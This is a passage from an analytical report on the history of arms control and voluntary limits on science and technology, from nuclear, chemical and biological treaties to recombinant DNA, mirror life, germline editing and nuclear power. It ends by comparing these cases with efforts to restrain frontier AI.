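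The bargain is under strain. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on language about Iran, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. A government without nuclear weapons could reasonably ask what it still gets in return for accepting inspections, especially if they don't protect its plants from attack.

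### Close to a bomb without having one

Nuclear latency is having the means to build a nuclear weapon but not having built one. Japan, the usual example, has a large nuclear industry and more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's measure.

A country can also become latent by enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7% to about 90% for a bomb. Most of the work is in reaching the first few per cent, so a country that makes fuel for power stations has already done much of the enrichment a bomb requires. The table is for a plant that can do 5,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste. That capacity is close to what the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep running.

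| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Time to make enough for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | None | 13 months |
| Power station fuel (5%) | 71% | Just under 4 months |
| Some research reactor fuel (20%) | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 98% | 9 days |

Turning the uranium into a working weapon would take longer. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The 2015 deal had restricted both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, because either alone could have shortened the time to a bomb.

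Latency may make restraint easier to accept, since a government that could build a bomb if a threat appeared has less reason to build one now. It also makes restraint more fragile, because neighbours have less warning if the government changes its mind.

### Countries that stopped, and one that left

Sweden began nuclear weapons research in 1945, and its military leaders wanted tactical weapons for use against a Soviet invasion. The governing Social Democrats were divided, so in the late 1950s they postponed a decision while scientists continued work that kept the option open. The bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and Swedish planners also hoped for American help in a war. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and gave up the option.

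South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It built six bombs, which President F. W. de Klerk had dismantled after he took office in 1989. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors then examined its records and sites. When de Klerk decided to disarm, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat had faded, so the weapons had lost much of their purpose. The white government may also have wanted to keep them from the African National Congress.

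In North Korea, inspectors found a problem but other governments couldn't agree on a good response. The country joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The treaty lets a party leave with three months' notice, on much the same terms as the Biological Weapons Convention. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. It froze its plutonium production in a 1994 deal with the United States but never let inspectors resolve the discrepancies. In 2000 the IAEA still expected to need three to four years to check the original declaration, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011).

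In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, and the deal broke down. The following January, North Korea again announced its withdrawal and claimed that it had only one day of notice left to give. It tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors first found the discrepancy. Other countries had had plenty of time to respond but no attractive way to do so, because war would have endangered millions of people in South Korea and China didn't want its neighbour to collapse.

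### The end of US-Russian limits

From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their largest nuclear weapons in a series of agreements. Both sides had reasons besides safety. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons to negotiate, and argues that President Nixon pursued a combination of them in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Officials who disagreed about the treaty's purpose could therefore still support it.

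New START, the last agreement in the series, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in over 50 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China.

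The American position has some logic, because China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, called a treaty with only one nuclear rival "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. But China refuses to join because it would have to accept limits while its arsenal was still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Daryl Kimball wrote in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States was still not negotiating with either country. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen in November has no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

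Sceptics think arms control favours cheats. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the process. The history of the INF Treaty, a 1987 ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, offers some support for this. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 but stayed in until 2019. By then, however, the two sides had long since destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it, and the later violation didn't undo that. Their cuts under various agreements and on their own initiative have also reduced the world's nuclear weapons from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

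### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered such weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 with no provision for inspectors. Any party can complain to the UN Security Council, where an accused permanent member has a veto.

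The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme, partly under a civilian front called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but had little proof until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

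Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections they had no good way to find out. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment. They also argued that visits could expose commercial secrets and defences against biological attack.

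Even so, most countries have probably never had a serious biological weapons programme, and no government openly claims a right to one. The Biological Weapons Convention seems to have worked reasonably well with governments that had little interest in the weapons, though it failed badly to restrain one that wanted them.

### Chemical weapons: inspections and a second failure

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. Iraq used them extensively against Iran in the 1980s and suffered little punishment. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans production and possession. Members must declare their stocks and weapons factories and destroy them under the watch of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit commercial plants that handle listed chemicals.

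A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the suspected country's territory. The OPCW's executive council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, so no country can veto an inspection of itself. But no member is known to have requested one, perhaps because a failed search would embarrass the accuser and invite a request in return.

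Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, in July 2023. The United States was the last to finish, 16 years after the original deadline, mainly because destroying the weapons safely was hard and local residents objected to burning them. By then most military planners no longer valued chemical weapons much, which made them easier to give up than nuclear ones.

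Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but had not declared everything. In April 2017 the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, according to a joint UN and OPCW investigation. Syrian forces also used chlorine, which the convention can't stop anyone from obtaining because water treatment and industry depend on it. Later in 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation.

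Destroying 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons probably still limited what the Syrian government could do. The inspectors also established who was responsible for several chemical attacks. But a permanent member of the Security Council protected Syria from UN penalties, and occasional air strikes by the United States and its allies didn't end the chemical attacks.

### Why do states hold back?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) that security explains only some decisions about whether to build them. India tested a bomb in 1974, ten years after China did. That is a long delay for a response to a threat, but the test helped Indira Gandhi's government at a time of domestic trouble. Leaders, scientists and military services may want or oppose a bomb for their own reasons, as in Sweden. Sagan also thought norms mattered, meaning shared ideas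 about how a respectable country behaves. France saw the bomb as a mark of a great power in the 1960s, while Ukraine in the 1990s associated giving up its inherited Soviet weapons with joining respectable international society. Ukraine also got security assurances and aid, so its decision fits other explanations too.

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) is about why countries don't use nuclear weapons, which is different from why they don't build them. She argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the United States didn't use them against enemies that had none, such as North Vietnam and Iraq. In the archives she found officials who considered using the weapons but regarded them as unacceptable, and others who resented that attitude as an obstacle. The taboo may be weaker among the public. In a 2017 study, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war with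 Iran to Americans, and nearly 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

Jacques Hymans puts more weight on states' inability to build nuclear weapons. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he counted seven dedicated weapons projects that began before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. He mostly blames leaders who interfered with their scientists and managed them badly. Bad management helps explain why Iraq and Libya failed, but not why Japan and Sweden held back, since both had capable engineers. Export controls and sabotage may also have caused some of the delays that Hymans attributes to management.

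Pressure from great powers explains several of the remaining cases. The United States made South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, abandon nuclear weapons work in the 1970s and 1980s. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that the threat of American sanctions has mostly worked by deterring countries from starting weapons programmes. Governments usually impose sanctions on countries that have already decided to endure them, so judging the policy by those cases makes it look less effective than it is. American pressure did not stop North Korea, which depended little on American trade or protection, or Pakistan, whose programme the United States tolerated in the 1980s because it needed help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

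Pressure seems to best explain the choices of American allies, while domestic politics seems to best explain the timing of decisions. The influence of norms is harder to test, because governments often give moral reasons for choices that also serve their interests. Too few countries have come close to building a nuclear weapon for anyone to separate these influences cleanly.

### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

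Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals rarely agree to avoid the cost of an arms race because inspectors who can see everything will also learn things that would help an enemy. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the lack of agreements, since a country could let inspectors look everywhere.

In their model, one country might arm in secret and the other wants to prevent it. Ignoring the discounting of future gains, the first country keeps to a deal if

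[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other country detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which a cheat would lose, G is the gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. A successful programme also ends the deal, because the new weapon soon becomes known.

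If λ is 0.2, S is 3, G is 10 and k is 0.5, the deal holds when the chance of detection is at least 37.5%. The country must let inspectors in only if spies and satellites can't achieve that alone. But if any inspection with more than a 30% chance of detection would also show the other country how to win a war, no level of inspection would satisfy both countries. They would then make no deal, even though both would prefer one.

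Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, where limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Satellites later made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors, and the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972.

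The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles, so satellites weren't enough to verify compliance. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring of a missile plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

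The same problem contributed to the 2003 war in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid weapons and guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman claim that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is hard to know, because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

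The chemical and biological conventions also fit the theory fairly well. Inspectors can check a chemical plant for banned substances while its owner covers unrelated equipment, and governments accepted that arrangement. American officials rejected biological inspections in part because they might expose secrets. The model also claims that a deal would always be possible if inspections were good enough and revealed nothing else. This claim is a weakness because it assumes that a country can respond to cheating as quickly under a deal as without one, but a government that trusts a treaty may disband the programme it would need to respond.

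Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors, better sensors and more open societies would ease the trade-off. Neutral inspectors help only if both countries trust them to keep secrets, and Iraq had good reason not to trust its inspectors. The Iran deal instead gave inspectors extensive access to civilian nuclear plants and left military bases largely alone. Critics saw this as a loophole, but Iran might not have signed otherwise.

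| Case | What it limited | Who wanted it | How countries checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Large warships | The main naval powers | Spies and press reports | Held for over a decade, until Japan and Germany abandoned naval limits |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All nuclear weapons and dangerous nuclear plants | The United States, with doubts | International ownership and inspection | The Soviet Union refused |
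| NPT, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | The superpowers and most other states | IAEA safeguards | Nine nuclear powers today, but little agreement on disarmament |
| Sweden, 1968 | Its own weapons option | Its government, after a long internal dispute | IAEA safeguards | Never built a bomb |
| South Africa, from 1989 | Its own six bombs | President de Klerk | IAEA inspection after the bombs were gone | Complete disarmament |
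| North Korea, 1985–2003 | Its nuclear programme | The United States and neighbouring countries | IAEA safeguards, with restricted access | Left the NPT and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Both superpowers | Satellites | Held, and led to further agreements |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based intermediate-range missiles | Both superpowers | Inspections and factory monitoring | Nearly 2,700 missiles destroyed, then collapse in 2019 |
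| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | The United States and Russia | Inspections until 2020, and data exchanges | Expired in February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | States that saw little military use for them | No inspections | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Most states | Declarations and inspections | All declared stockpiles destroyed |
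| Syria, 2013 | Its chemical weapons | The United States and Russia | OPCW inspections | 1,300 tonnes removed, but later attacks with sarin and chlorine |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | The UN Security Council | Intrusive inspections that Iraq obstructed | Disarmament that nobody could confirm, then war |
| Iran, 2015 | Uranium enrichment and plutonium production | The United States, Europe, Russia and China | Inspections, mainly of civilian sites | The United States left in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60% |

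## Why were some research fields and civilian technologies held back?

Much of the restraint in civilian science began with researchers worried about their own field. Governments usually acted later, through laws or conditions on funding. Opposition to civilian nuclear power, by contrast, came mostly from local residents and environmental groups, and rising costs stopped many reactors that no law had banned.

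| Case | Who first called for restraint | What stopped | What enforced it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists | Two kinds of experiment | Peer pressure, then funding rules | Seven months, then a few years of strict rules |
| Human germline editing | Scientists, ethicists and legislators | Pregnancies from edited embryos | National laws and professional norms | Continues, with one known breach |
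| Making pathogens more dangerous | Scientists | Some virus experiments | Control of US federal funding | 2014 to 2017, and again since 2025 |
| Mirror life | Scientists, including some in the field | Work towards a mirror bacterium | Researchers' own choices, then a US funding ban | Since December 2024 |
| Nuclear power | Local residents | New reactors in many countries | Bans, licensing rules and cost | Decades, but now weakening |

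### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to defer two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment: giving bacteria new toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. No law required this, but researchers seem to have complied almost everywhere.

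The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that increased with the risk. The more dangerous work would need secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The organisers had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda, which probably made agreement easier.

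The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in 1976. An institution that broke them could lose its grants, but a company without NIH money was free to ignore them. The public also had some influence, as when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months.

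NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. No accident had harmed anyone, and tests suggested the usual laboratory bacteria were much safer than people had feared. Commercial interest was also growing, and US regulators approved genetically engineered insulin in 1982. The delay therefore did fairly little harm. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the alarm a mistake, but nobody could have been sure of that at the time. The guidelines still exist in a much looser form. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces bureaucracy for low-risk work.

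### Mirror life

The main molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

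The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade, and asked researchers not to try and funders not to fund it. They wanted work on individual mirror-image molecules, which may make good drugs, to continue. One of them, Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and dropped the project.

In February 2025, at a meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference, dozens of participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. The US government went further in July 2026 with a policy on dangerous biology that applies to federally funded research. According to *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the prohibited work. The policy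 does not stop laboratories in other countries from trying to create them without US funding.

### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations inherit the change. Many countries banned it long before anyone could do it well. A 1997 Council of Europe treaty prohibits altering the genomes of people's descendants in the countries that are party to it. Since 2015 the US Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that, of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited such pregnancies (five with exceptions) and none explicitly allowed them.

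In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, but no criminal law dealt with it directly. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China then made implanting edited embryos a crime. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but didn't warn the public. Professional norms had kept most researchers away from such experiments, but they didn't stop He, who expected to become famous for breaking them.

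Scientists disagreed about what to do next on heritable editing. Some called in 2019 for a fixed-term global moratorium, while national academies preferred to set out the conditions for a first acceptable use. An international summit in 2023 still called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time". In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to research whether embryo editing can be made safe.

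So far the bans on editing embryos have had little effect on prospective parents, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help the few couples whose embryos would all have the disease, or people who want to enhance their children, which is much of what opponents fear.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

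In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations might start a human pandemic, but critics feared that the altered virus could cause one. Leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work in January 2012, but it lasted a year.

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause followed accidents with anthrax and flu at the government's own laboratories and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials. It stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let ten continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced case-by-case reviews.

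A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). They missed the deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the new policy, told Reason (2025) that officials had no practical reason to miss it. Meanwhile, NIH had suspended research that might prove too dangerous, and the scientists affected did not know what they would need to do to resume.

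The replacement, released in July 2026, bans federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) lists seven outcomes that can bring work under the ban, including making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines and recreating an extinct one. The work must also be able to cause significant harm to society. Earlier rules relied on a list of pathogens, so research on unlisted pathogens could escape them. A new independent board will review borderline projects, and research that NIH had already flagged stays suspended until agencies finish their guidance.

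Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). This is a strong threat to universities, but much less so to private laboratories that don't seek federal grants.

The American Society for Microbiology warns that restrictions on gain-of-function research could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Nobody has a good way to measure that harm or the restrictions' benefit, because doing so would mean estimating which vaccines and warnings the banned experiments would have produced and how many accidents they would have caused.

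### Why did so many countries stop building reactors?

Local protests stopped a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and similar campaigns later grew into national movements. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, compares how four countries responded. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and had closed all its plants by 1990. In 2011, after Fukushima, 94% of Italian voters rejected a revival, and Germany decided to phase out its reactors, closing the last in April 2023. France had protests too, but its government had announced a huge building programme without public or parliamentary debate, and reactors came to supply about 70% of the country's electricity.

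The United States never banned nuclear power, but no reactor begun between 1978 and 2013 has been finished. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger mostly blames safety rules that kept getting stricter, especially when they changed during construction. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* also blames the rising cost of labour and materials, and the American habit of building each reactor to a different design.

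The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 worsened the decline of nuclear power but can't have started it. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered in the five years before the accident. Demand for electricity had been growing more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates hurt projects that took a decade to earn anything.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. But a rule that forces builders to redo finished work also requires more supervision, so these figures don't show how much of the increase regulation caused.

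Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that the cost increases were a policy choice, because some countries avoided them. China's nuclear output has grown by almost 800% in two decades, while America's has stayed flat. South Korea is the only country in Heninger's comparison where building costs have not risen since 1970. These examples show that a country can build reactors affordably, but not how much of the American problem was due to regulation and how much to poor management.

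Heninger estimates what the United States gave up by assuming that, under better rules, nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of the country's 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, the direct saving would be

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. But coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity in 2022, so nuclear power would have had to replace all of it. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths. The German figures depend less on guesses about better rules. Each year, closing half of Germany's reactors cost about $3.4 billion, including damage to the climate, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths. The closures avoided about $0.2 billion in accident risks and waste costs.

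#### The revival

Governments and technology companies now want more nuclear power, partly for AI data centres. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island if its owner restarted it. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out in 2025, and that May President Trump ordered changes to the US nuclear regulator. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that weakening regulation could lead officials to accept more public exposure to radiation.

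Cost may be a bigger obstacle to nuclear power than public opinion. According to the Cato Institute, the American and British governments started building programmes in the 2000s after the industry promised reactors for $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, before finance charges. At that price, the two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia would have cost at most about $4.5 billion. They cost about $35 billion, including finance, and came into service in 2023 and 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that delays and overruns have repeatedly ended earlier nuclear revivals.

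### Was restraint cheap because nobody wanted the technology?

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, thinks restraint of technology is ordinary. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that she believes people have slowed because of safety or ethics, from fracking to medical research. In one example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. She also points out that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, despite having no explicit agreement to avoid it. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces opposing those choices are "feebler than commonly thought".

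AI Impacts looked for cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harm to others. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers brainstormed, asked around and chose promising examples. They investigated nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They only listed another eleven cases, including human genetic engineering, in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has listed about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis.

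Searching for examples of restraint can show that it happens, but not how often it succeeds. To learn that, researchers would need to list tempting and dangerous technologies and count how many were developed anyway. Searching only for examples could overstate how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the failures. It could also understate it, because a technology that nobody built leaves few records.

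A more damaging objection is that most of these technologies weren't very tempting. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, and human cloning because it would take decades to bring any advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since nothing else could replace them and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. The three have an interest in this conclusion because they run a company that aims to automate work, but their argument still deserves an answer. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* partly concedes that developers may have had little incentive. If covid vaccines had arrived two months earlier, society would have gained enormously, but Pfizer might not have earned much more.

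The biology cases mostly fit the objection. Drugs can be made without a whole mirror bacterium, embryo testing can do most of what germline editing is meant to do, and few companies could make money from a more dangerous flu virus. Recombinant DNA had the clearest commercial future of the four, and its moratorium was the shortest. However, the evidence of danger also weakened as commercial use came closer, so we can't tell from this case whether the weaker evidence or the prospect of profit ended the restrictions.

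Nuclear power fits this pattern less well, because restraint helped make it unattractive. Construction usually gets cheaper with practice. If each doubling of the number of reactors cut costs by a fifth, three doublings would roughly halve them. When opponents and regulators stopped construction, they also stopped that learning, and the high price then became a reason not to build more. The think tank AEI says that Vogtle's second new reactor cost much less than its first, which suggests that some of the learning can restart.

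People's beliefs about a technology's dangers also affect how tempting it looks. Grace argues that people who expect a machine to ruin them have no more reason to build it than to build a useless one. Mirror life seems to be an example. The US National Science Foundation was funding work towards a mirror cell in 2019, but researchers gave up the goal after studying what such a cell might do. They also stopped before anyone had built one. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulation prevents a new technology much more easily than it stops the spread of one whose designs already exist and whose benefits are clear.

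## Where do comparisons with AI break down?

No earlier technology resembles frontier AI in every way that matters for restraint. AI chips are probably easier to trace than uranium, for example, but a finished model is far easier to copy than a bomb. The table gives rough judgements on nine properties. "Harder" means the property makes frontier AI harder to restrain than the technology at the top of the column.

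| Property | Uranium | Dangerous pathogens | Germline editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Number of capable actors | Easier for now | Easier | Easier |
| Visibility of the physical input | Easier to trace, harder to tell what it is doing | Easier | Easier |
| Whether the amount needed shrinks | Harder | Easier today, but less so each year | Easier today, but less so each year |
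| Copying the finished product | Harder | Similar | Harder |
| Clarity of the forbidden line | Harder | Similar | Harder |
| Separating civilian from military use | Harder | Similar | Harder, since editing has little military use |
| Agreement about the danger | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Already in wide use | Harder | Harder | Harder |

### Properties that favour restraint

Few organisations can train a frontier model, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China, so two governments could stop most frontier training today. By contrast, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and others such as Japan could build them. Many biology laboratories could alter a virus, and many fertility clinics own much of the equipment for editing an embryo. This advantage in restraining AI may not last, because rivals tend to catch up with any given model within months.

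Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* argues that chip supply chains are also much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. It would be fairer to compare chipmakers with the countries that can enrich uranium, but there are over a dozen of those, so his point stands. Chip purchases leave records too. William Fithian, who co-wrote the hardwired pause proposal, told Nautilus that a business buying $10 million of computer equipment will report it to the tax authorities, because otherwise it loses a large deduction. A government running a secret project has no such incentive, though.

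A serious violation of an AI treaty would take up more physical space than a nuclear or biological one. The uranium for one bomb takes up little more than a litre, and a dangerous virus fits in a test tube, whereas a frontier training run can occupy over 100,000 chips for months. But a chip looks the same whatever it computes, whereas inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is.

### Properties that work against it

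Commercial value is probably the biggest difference. Most civilian technologies that countries held back had substitutes or few buyers, whereas frontier developers have committed hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect to sell better models.

A ban on AI would take a useful tool away from hundreds of millions of people, but they could keep using current models under a limit on the next ones. Most of the proposed treaties let companies keep selling the models they have, so AI's wide use is less of an obstacle to them than it would be to a ban.

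The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, but the compute needed for a given AI capability has been falling about threefold a year. If the uranium requirement had fallen at that rate, the 25 kilograms that inspectors worry about would have become about 100 grams after five years. Dangerous work in biology already needs little equipment, and AI is moving towards the same point.

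Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen model can be copied as many times as the thief likes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, although the thief still needs chips to run it. Pathogens are the closest match, since they copy themselves, though they don't need a data centre.

Germline editing has the clearest line, because a pregnancy either began with an edited embryo or it didn't. No limit on AI compute or capability is as clear. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes the problem as a move from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether a capability is dangerous. It contrasts AI with sarin, which is the easiest chemical case because it has no civilian use. Chlorine, which has many, would have been a closer comparison.

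Finally, governments agree less about the danger of AI than they did about nuclear weapons. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the atomic bombings of 1945 made the nuclear threat obvious before countries created the IAEA, while experts still dispute whether and when AI might cause a catastrophe. Brundage is more hopeful, since almost nobody wants AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easy to build. But agreement about a danger isn't enough, as the failure of the Baruch Plan a year after Hiroshima showed.

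### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Coe and Vaynman's model describes a trade-off between catching cheating and protecting secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make this trade-off hardest, and they consider two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If both use it widely, an inspector checking one weapon will also learn about many other things.

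| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
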